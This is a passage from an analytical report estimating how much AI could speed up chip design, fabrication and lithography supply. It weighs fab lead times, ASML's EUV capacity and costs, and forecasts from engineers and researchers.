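|---|---|---|
| New design on an existing node | Making masks, processing wafers, packaging | About half a year to the first chips |
| New node in an existing fab | Process development, some new machines, raising yield | Several years |
| New machines or fabs | Construction, installation, raising yield | 3–5 years for a fab, often longer for a new type of machine |

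Jalapeño's first chips arrived six months after tape-out, which fits the first row. For the second row, TSMC plans to start producing A14 in 2028, about three years after N2, and it begins developing each node well before the previous one reaches production.

*TSMC projects over 30％ sales growth* (Lisa Wang, 2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, and that "There are no shortcuts." UDN's *特斯拉計畫自建晶圓廠 魏哲家：晶圓代工沒有捷徑* (2026) adds that the ramp-up is spent on volume production and improving yield, and that Wei was describing a project that goes smoothly. A ramp-up of one to two years would allow only about three to seven full wafer cycles. Wei was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan to build a rival fab, so he had some reason to make the business sound difficult.

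A new generation of chipmaking machine takes years to reach volume production, even when the basic technology already works. In 2022, ASML expected chipmakers to use its high-NA EUV machines (numerical aperture 0.55) in volume production in 2025. However, *Financial performance*, part of ASML's annual report, records sales of two in 2024 and four in 2025. IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that Samsung and TSMC did not commit to using them until the third quarter of 2026.

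Forecasters have generally used shorter delays. Davidson's 2023 model uses an average delay of one year between a hardware improvement and its use, covering both improvements that need new fabs and those that don't. Manufacturers then still need months or years to produce enough of the new chips to matter. Davidson and his Forethought co-authors described the chip technology loop as having a delay of months, but they have since agreed that improvements at ASML take longer. Zihao Wang's scenarios for 2027 to 2031 assume that AI shortens fabrication by 0 to 9 percent, though he stresses that these figures are hypothetical.

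The length of the delay strongly affects how much a feedback loop can improve chips. Suppose each round of research makes chips 1.5 times as good, and AI does the research instantly. If new chips take six months to arrive, eight rounds fit into four years and chips become about 25 times as good. If they take four years, only one round fits and chips become 1.5 times as good. Companies can work on several improvements at once, but the AI that does the next round can run only on chips that have already been made.

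The delay would also probably grow over time, which an average doesn't show. AI could begin with designs that existing fabs can make, and these would arrive quickly. Once designers had made most of the improvements that existing machines allow, further progress would depend on new nodes and machines, and the loop would slow down.

### Measured effects of AI in fabs

Chipmakers already use AI to run their factories, but few have published measured results. The most general figure comes from a 2026 industry analysis that Wang cites. It reports that, in selected applications, AI raised equipment throughput by about 3 to 5 percent and shortened the reviews engineers do before changing a process. Wang points out that higher throughput may not speed up deliveries if wafers then wait at the next machine.

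At the busiest machine, though, a small gain in speed can have a large effect. If a machine in the simple queue above is busy 90 percent of the time, making it 5 percent faster cuts the average time at that machine by a third, provided the number of wafers stays the same. A fab with unmet orders would probably start more wafers instead, so it would sell about 5 percent more chips and its queues would be as long as before.

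Evidence on process control is mostly descriptive. GlobalFoundries has replaced engineers' monitoring of individual charts with AI that looks for patterns across all the measurements. According to *AI Is Both the Problem and the Solution Driving Semiconductor Manufacturing Forward*, the system sometimes detects a problem hours or days before it would show up in data on finished products. That could save many wafers, since a machine that drifts out of adjustment damages every wafer it processes until somebody notices. The company didn't say how much its yield had improved.

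ASML reports using AI to plan the order of production steps, diagnose faults in customers' machines and correct for tiny disturbances. The machines are so precise that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter. ASML gives no figures for the effect of using AI.

AI may also reduce testing after fabrication. Wang reports that the chipmaker NXP studied products that undergo 41 to 164 tests and proposed dropping 42 to 74 percent of the tests for some of them. The time saved could be much smaller, because some tests take far longer than others. Leaving out a test that catches a rare defect would also pass that defect on to a customer.

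The biggest measured speedup near the fab, the roughly 57-fold acceleration of mask calculations, came mainly from faster computing. None of these results suggests that AI has yet reduced the months a wafer spends in the fab by much. But the published effects come from tools that monitor and adjust existing processes, so they are weak evidence of what an AI could do if it redesigned the process or the factory.

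### What the machines cost

An EUV machine is one of the most expensive products in any factory. In 2001, companies quoted $15 to $20 million each for machines they had not yet built. By 2010 the price was $120 million. ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV systems in 2025, and Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts their total value at €11.6 billion, or about €242 million each. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports 17 systems for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly the same average.

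Heise's *Lithography systems* puts the price of a High-NA machine at around €350 million and an ordinary one at €170 to €200 million. If the four High-NA machines sold in 2025 cost about €350 million each, the other 44 averaged about €232 million, so the newest ordinary machines probably cost more than Heise's range. They also process more wafers an hour. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML says productivity rose from 160 to 220 wafers an hour with the model that made up most of its 2025 sales.

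TSMC's spending gives an idea of the total cost of manufacturing. The company planned to invest up to $56 billion in 2026, after investing $101 billion over the previous three years. That 2026 maximum is more than five times the roughly $10 billion in payments for EUV that VerWey lists.

### Whether money is the obstacle

High costs slow progress only if nobody is willing to pay them. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that investors would pay them if AI were valuable enough. A chip that cost $2 an hour to run and could do the work of a skilled office worker might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would then put trillions of dollars into making more chips.

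The cost of lithography per chip supports this reply. Suppose a €240 million EUV machine runs for five years, is available 80 percent of the time and exposes 220 wafers an hour. It would make about 7.7 million exposures, so its purchase price works out to about €31 per exposure, or €620 for a wafer that needs 20 exposures. That wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100, and the finished processors sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. An AI company could afford to pay much more for EUV machines than it does, even if the real cost of exposure were several times higher and memory and packaging were included.

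As of 2026, ASML's customers want and can afford more machines than it can supply. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and by another 30 percent in 2028, to 1.69 times its current level. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that this won't meet demand in either year, and that some customers are already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030. ASML has started building a large new site in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't be ready until 2029.

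ASML's suppliers are part of the difficulty. ASML itself reportedly makes only 15 percent of an EUV machine, which contains about 100,000 parts from suppliers. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers across the company. In 2022, when ASML wanted to go from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, the head of its EUV factory told Hofman that the suppliers' capacity was a bigger problem than hiring or building space. ASML sold 48 in 2025, though weak demand for some kinds of chip may have contributed to the shortfall.

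Money could help these suppliers expand, but somebody has to commit it years before the chips go on sale, which is risky in an industry with a history of slumps. Worldwide chip sales fell by 32 percent after the dot-com crash of 2001, which left companies with less to spend on research. TSMC's Wei said in April 2026 that his company doesn't normally add capacity to a node once it has reached its target, but TSMC is now making an exception for 3 nm. Customers can take on some of the risk by paying in advance, as Intel, Samsung and TSMC did for ASML in 2012.

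The capital argument is therefore weak on cost but stronger on timing. Investors may not spend trillions on new fabs until AI has proved valuable, and the fabs would then open three to five years later. In the meantime, chipmakers could switch existing production lines from phone and computer chips to AI chips. This could quickly produce a large increase in the supply of AI chips, but it could only be done once.

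With enough money, companies can buy spare machines and try several designs for a light source at once. But they can't run an experiment that depends on an earlier result until they have that result. Experienced engineers and reliable suppliers also take time to develop. 80,000 Hours expects AI-directed robots to speed up construction eventually, since they could build factories and then more robots. But in its scenario that relies mainly on chips and robots, it still expects the acceleration to take 5 to 20 years.

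### Getting more from existing machines

A fab could produce more working chips without any new machines by improving yield. A standard approximation, which assumes that defects land at random, is:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

For a large die of 8 square centimetres and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 45 percent. Halving the defects raises it to 67 percent, which gives about 1.5 times as many perfect chips from the same wafers. Removing every defect would give 2.2 times as many. The real gain would be smaller, because designers include spare circuits and can sell a chip with a few faulty circuits switched off. Better yield could relieve a shortage for a year or two, but it can't sustain long-term growth.

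Upgrades to machines that fabs already own may be more promising. ASML carried out many such upgrades in 2025 and sees them as one way to relieve the shortage before its new site opens. An upgrade from 160 to 220 wafers an hour would raise a machine's output by 38 percent. At the higher speed, the 48 systems sold in 2025 would match 66 at the lower one, more than the 60 ASML was aiming for in 2022. AI that helped engineers design better light sources or resists could therefore increase production before a new fab is ready. Production would rise only until etching, deposition or another step became the bottleneck.

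Designers can also reduce the number of EUV exposures per chip, as TSMC did when it redesigned a wiring layer in N2. Fabs can use DUV machines for some layers instead, but this requires more steps and creates more chances for defects.

A completely new lithography method is the most ambitious way round the bottleneck, and probably the slowest. It would need its own light or particle source, masks, resists and measuring equipment, all working together at hundreds of exposures an hour. Electron beams, for example, already draw the finest patterns on masks but have been too slow to print wafers in volume. If a new method took 15 to 19 years, the rough estimate for a faster EUV programme, one first demonstrated today would enter volume production between 2041 and 2045. A stronger light source that fitted existing EUV scanners could arrive much sooner, because chipmakers could keep their masks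 and most of their EUV expertise.

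## What engineers and forecasters have estimated

Experiments and finished chips show what AI has done so far, but engineers and forecasters have had to rely largely on judgement to estimate what much more capable systems could do. Some of their estimates are several years old, so later events offer a partial check.

### The 2021 debate over chip layout

In June 2021, just after Nature published Google's paper on AI chip layout, a writer on AI forecasting started an online discussion about how much such automation mattered. The writer admitted to knowing very little about the industry, but guessed that it wasn't a big deal. Better layouts might raise the FLOP per dollar for training AI by 10 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the second and 2.5 percent in the third, as designers used up the easy improvements. If the gains kept halving, they would eventually total about 21 percent when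 compounded, or roughly six months of progress at the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

For layout alone, even this modest guess looks too high. AlphaChip's layouts in the Nature paper used only about 4 percent less power than the engineers' layouts. On open designs, conventional software has since done as well as AlphaChip or better. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the layouts "superhuman" and implies that the advantage should grow with experience instead of halving every year, but Google hasn't published measurements showing this.

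The guess fits the evidence better as an estimate for all AI design work. OpenAI's models saved area in Jalapeño's matrix units that could allow about 11 percent more peak arithmetic, which is close to the writer's figure for the first year. Nobody has published the series of yearly gains needed to test whether the gains shrink as fast as the writer expected.

An engineer who had worked in physical design and processor verification said that better layout would raise performance by less than 1 percent. Wires can be shortened only so far, and processors often do other work while they wait for data, so a signal that arrives sooner may save no time. A bad layout can lower performance by much more than 1 percent. For example, the engineers' layout of the BlackParrot processor could run about 12 percent faster than AlphaChip's. But the engineer was considering a company that already has good layouts,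 which has much less to gain.

The engineer expected a far bigger effect on working time. Placement and routing software often ran for a week, the teams that looked after it could number in the hundreds, and designers had to wait for its results before trying their next idea. But the engineer doubted companies would use the saved time to finish earlier. They were used to a new chip every year or two, and a team that saved a month would probably spend it improving the design.

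OpenAI's team also used AI to keep improving Jalapeño until late in the project. The chip still reached tape-out quickly, so a company in a hurry can probably use some of AI's benefit to finish sooner.

### Verification and custom chips since 2021

The same engineer ruled out automated verification within ten years, because mathematical proof tools had been improving slowly and steadily and large companies would be reluctant to change procedures they had spent decades building.

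Five years later, this looks too pessimistic about many individual tasks. According to AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design*, a round of tests can involve millions of simulations and thousands of problems, which engineers used to sort largely by hand. AI agents can now help group similar problems and decide which to tackle first. PhoneArena reports that Samsung needed to test a chip while some of its parts were still under development. An AI model helped create software versions of the missing parts, and a job Samsung had expected to take more than a month took about two days. Much of the time saved came from not having to wait for the real parts.

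EDA vendors claim even larger gains. Wang cites a Cadence announcement about a validation loop that shrank from five weeks to under a day, and a Synopsys demonstration of producing validated RTL up to 50 times as fast. These figures cover only selected tasks, and Wang warns against multiplying them or treating them as savings on a whole chip. No company has yet shown that it can verify a complicated new chip without people, so the engineer's prediction could still come true if "automated" means fully automated.

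The most optimistic reply in 2021 came from a developer who had worked on hardware design tools. The developer cared less about better layouts than about how soon a custom chip could be ready for a new kind of AI model, and estimated that custom hardware might run novel tasks 10 to 1,000 times as fast and existing tasks 2 to 50 times as fast.

One of the developer's examples was sorting. A simple program sorts a list by comparing neighbouring numbers and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. With 1,000 numbers, an ordinary processor may need about 500,000 comparisons, one after another. A chip with a comparison circuit between every pair of neighbouring memory cells can make many comparisons at once and finish in about 1,000 rounds. That is a roughly 500-fold gain over the simple program, but only about tenfold over a better program, which needs about 10,000 comparisons on the ordinary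 processor.

The developer also cited past speedups. GPUs had been 5 to 10 times as fast as general-purpose processors for deep learning, and Google's TPUs had been 15 to 30 times as fast as the mix of processors and GPUs that Google had used before. Together with better software, these gains made a total speedup of 100 to 400 times. Multiplying these figures probably counts some of the gain twice, because Google's earlier mix included general-purpose processors.

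Another participant objected that these steps couldn't continue. GPUs and TPUs were faster because more of their transistors did useful arithmetic, and that share can't exceed 100 percent. For instance, if a quarter of a chip's transistors do useful work, perfect specialisation can make it at most four times as fast. The participant thought the remaining speedup was less than a factor of ten.

The developer largely agreed, saying that TPUs were probably within a factor of four of the practical optimum for their tasks and that the 1,000-fold figure was relative to general-purpose processors. An AI company that already uses GPUs or TPUs would therefore gain far less than 1,000-fold. Even a fourfold gain would equal about three and a half years of progress at the recent rate, so both positions were fairly optimistic once they used the same baseline.

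The ceiling can also change, because which arithmetic is useful depends on the model, including how many bits its numbers need. The objection is strongest when the model is fixed and weaker if designers can change the model and the chip together.

Jalapeño outperforms Nvidia's Blackwell systems by less than a factor of two per watt, which is closer to the critic's position. But Jalapeño is a fairly general chip for familiar kinds of model, while the developer's largest figures were for hardware that appears within days of a new type of model, which no company has built yet.

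The participants also discussed whether AI would let more companies and countries enter the industry. The physical-design engineer thought design knowledge was the main barrier, because a newcomer could pay TSMC to make the chips. OpenAI entered with a team that averaged fewer than 100 people, which suggests that the design barrier has fallen, although OpenAI could hire experts and had Broadcom's help. Manufacturing has become a bigger obstacle than the engineer expected, because factories cannot meet the current demand for advanced chips. The writer who began the discussion had already suspected that production was the main bottleneck.

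### A Samsung engineer's estimate for factories

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States has estimated that an AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in the industry's total production capacity from 7 percent a year to between 8.4 and 9.1 percent. For leading-edge chips, at 7 nm and below, growth would rise from 14 percent to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent. The engineer was giving a personal view, not Samsung's.

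Both ranges come from multiplying the baseline by 1.2 and 1.3. Over three years, leading-edge capacity would grow by 59 to 65 percent instead of 48 percent. The world would then have 8 to 11 percent more capacity than without the AI, a level it would otherwise reach about seven to ten months later.

The engineer gave reasons for expecting a small effect but didn't calculate the 20 to 30 percent estimate from them. AI would analyse defects and plan construction much faster, and train technicians better. Fabs would still have to run real wafers, because a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350 and some faults appear only when a fab processes 1,000 wafers a day. Assembling an EUV machine and installing it in a fab takes seven to nine months, and each new fab has to wait for its share of the machines.

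Humanoid robots wouldn't change the estimate much either. Machines already move and process the wafers in leading-edge fabs, so the fabs need people mainly for maintenance and repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal to a machine could cause enormous losses, and companies would want to test robots for months before trusting them. The industry is short of technicians, but the engineer said some entry-level courses take only eight to ten weeks. Training people might therefore be quicker than building millions of robots.

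The engineer was 70 to 80 percent confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks, much less confident about what the AI could do, and called the final figure a guess. The supporting numbers aren't entirely reliable. ASML's shipments of EUV machines are given as about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. ASML recorded sales of 48 in 2025, so the yearly figure is much closer. The mistake doesn't change the estimate of 20 to 30 percent, which isn't based on a particular number of machines.

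The baseline probably comes from the industry association SEMI, which forecasts that advanced chipmaking capacity will grow by 69 percent over the four years through 2028, or 14 percent a year. SEMI attributes the growth to AI and expects annual spending on equipment for 2 nm and newer nodes to rise from $19 billion in 2024 to $43 billion in 2028, so the baseline already includes a good deal of demand from AI companies. An AI that could do all office work would attract much more investment than SEMI assumed, and the Samsung engineer did not account for this separately.

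The estimate also covers only the next two to three years, about as long as it takes to build a fab. Even an AI that greatly sped up the design of factories and machines would have little effect by then. Davidson and his Forethought co-authors gave an 80 percent chance that chip production alone would accelerate AI progress, but they considered a longer period and assumed that robots could eventually do the physical work.

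The engineer listed several developments that would justify a higher estimate. One is accurate simulation of yield without test wafers. Another is a rise in ASML's output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would show that the limits were mostly organisational. That rise would be several times the 69 percent increase in capacity that ASML currently plans over two years. The others are a quick replacement for EUV and the discovery of another industry in which automation has removed the need for physical trials.

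### A formula for the whole project

Wang has worked out how much time AI could save on a complete chip project between 2027 and 2031. The method divides the project into stages, gives each stage a share of the total time, and divides that share by an assumed speedup:

new time / old time = extra checking + sum of (share of stage / speedup of stage)

Extra checking is the time people spend keeping records and approving what AI has done. The next table shows the central scenario for an ASIC, a chip designed for one purpose.

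| Stage | Share of time now | Speedup | Time left, as share of old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 4 times | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 times | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 times | 16.0% |
| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 1.03 times | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualifying the finished chip | 10% | 1.2 times | 8.3% |
| Extra checking | 0% | None | 3.0% |
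| Total | 100% | 1.47 times | 68.0% |

The project takes 32 percent less time, so it is 1.47 times as fast. Speeding up verification saves more time than speeding up RTL writing, even though the speedup is half as large, because verification takes more than twice as much time to begin with. The conservative scenario gives a speedup of 1.16 and the most optimistic one gives 2.

Wang made up all these shares and speedups to show how the formula works, and doesn't present them as industry averages. The formula is still useful because anyone can put in other numbers. If AI did the first two stages instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining stages and the extra checking would take 53 percent of the old time, making the project 1.89 times as fast. If AI made both stages 50 times as fast, the figure in Synopsys's claim, the project would be 1.85 times as fast. After a certain point, better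 RTL tools hardly speed up the project unless something else improves too.

Integration and physical checks also consist mostly of thinking and computing. If AI made them instant as well, the project would be three times as fast. A much larger speedup would require faster fabrication or testing.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on where the project ends, even though the AI is equally good in all three cases. In the central scenario, the speedup is 1.83 for a reusable block of logic that never goes to a fab by itself and 1.69 for a design that runs on an FPGA.

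The 20 percent share for fabrication is open to question. If fabrication and assembly took five months and made up 20 percent of a project, the whole project would take 25 months. Jalapeño took 15 months from first RTL to first chips, and six of those months, or 40 percent, came after tape-out. As design gets faster, fabrication takes up more of the total, and each further speedup in design saves less time.

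The formula also leaves out mistakes that force a company to make the chip again. Wang thinks that avoiding these could matter more than speeding up any single stage, and suggests adding the probability of each mistake multiplied by the delay it causes. For example, if 80 percent of projects need a second fabrication run that adds six months, the average delay is 4.8 months. An AI that found enough faults to halve that probability would save an average of 2.4 months per project, even if it made no stage faster.

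*Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (Chen, 2026) gives a more optimistic estimate. Chen, a senior architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, thinks development could fall to a third of its present length, and that many projects will take six to nine months. Chen says design problems that once took weeks or even a quarter to fix now often take days. Chen gives no data but bases this claim on project reviews, and a senior architect sees many of them.

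Wafers for advanced chips take 14 to 20 weeks to make, so a six-to-nine-month project that included fabrication would leave about one to six months for everything else. Chen's prediction is much more plausible if it covers only the time up to tape-out, which Jalapeño has already reached in nine months by OpenAI's count. Chen also expects production limits to show up sooner once design gets faster, much as the formula implies.

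### Surveys and forecasting questions

Far more surveys cover when AI will reach certain abilities than how it will affect chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions for experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions). The questions covered AI's effect on AI research, the value and hiring of technology companies, and the building of very large data centres. These topics affect how many chips companies will want to buy, but forecasts about them give little indication of how quickly the chips themselves will improve.

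An earlier tournament run by the same institute in 2022 did include some questions about hardware prices. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. A price forecast combines AI's contribution with everything else that affects prices, such as competition and new process nodes, so two people could agree on the price of computing in 2030 and still disagree about how much AI had helped.

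A better question would be what FLOP per dollar will be in 2032 if AI does most chip design, and what it will be if design tools stay as they are today. Only one of these conditions could come true, so nobody could fully check the answers. Forecasters could add questions whose answers can be checked later, such as how many EUV machines ASML will sell in 2028, or how long the next ten custom AI chips will take to go from first RTL to first silicon.

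The lack of surveys matters because the existing estimates come from people with quite different kinds of knowledge. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective*, an essay for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, accepts that long-range forecasts should rely on broad trends, but finds that well-known models of AI progress, including Davidson's, treat some of their most important parameters superficially. For example, Davidson uses a single average delay of one year for new hardware, which covers both a new chip layout and a new factory.

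Engineers tend to make the opposite mistake. They know which steps are slow today but may assume that tools will keep improving at their past pace. The physical-design engineer judged the future of verification by the slow progress of mathematical proof tools, but within a few years language models were taking a different approach, writing tests and tracing faults.

### Design time, chip quality and output

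Many of the estimates seem to contradict each other because they concern different quantities. The next table adds a cost estimate from the consultancy McKinsey, whose *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* puts possible manufacturing savings at up to $45 billion in as few as four years.

| Estimate | Quantity | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting writer, 2021 | Quality: FLOP per dollar, from better layout | About 21% in total |
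| Physical-design engineer, 2021 | Quality: performance, from better layout | Under 1% |
| Tool developer, 2021 | Quality: speed on one novel task, from a custom chip | 10 to 1,000 times |
| Samsung engineer | Output: growth of leading-edge capacity | From 14% to 16.8–18.2% a year |
| Wang | Time: specification to qualified chip | 1.16 to 2 times as fast |
| Chen | Time: development of a chip | Up to 3 times as fast |
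| McKinsey | Cost of manufacturing | Up to $45 billion saved |
| Davidson and colleagues | Probability that chip research by AI would accelerate AI progress | About 65% |

A person could believe, without contradiction, that AI will cut development time by two thirds, improve layouts by less than 1 percent and raise factory capacity by a tenth. The estimates in the first two rows do conflict, because both concern the benefit of better layout. There is also a real disagreement over how much improvement is still available from specialisation.

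Forecasts can diverge most when converting one quantity into another, such as time saved into chip improvement, because this takes an extra assumption. If a chip takes 24 months from specification to finished device, and AI shortens this by 32 percent, as in Wang's central scenario, the chip arrives nearly eight months earlier. How much better chips become as a result depends on what drives their improvement.

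Improvements may come from new process nodes and new kinds of memory, so designers can't change how often they arrive. Faster design would then bring each improvement to customers nearly eight months sooner. With performance per dollar growing 49 percent a year, the chips on sale would be about 29 percent better than otherwise, and this lead would stay the same.

The other possibility is that each round of design improves chips by a set amount, regardless of when it happens. If rounds follow each other 1.47 times as fast and each improves chips as much as before, growth rises from 49 to about 80 percent a year. After five years, chips would be nearly 19 times as good as today's, compared with about 9.5 times if the speedup only made them arrive earlier and 7.3 times without any speedup.

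Recent chips have improved in both ways. Nvidia's Blackwell generation made large gains without a new node, but designers also depend on faster memory and better packaging, which other companies develop on their own schedules. The 80 percent rate would last only while architects still had enough good ideas for chips that existing factories can make.
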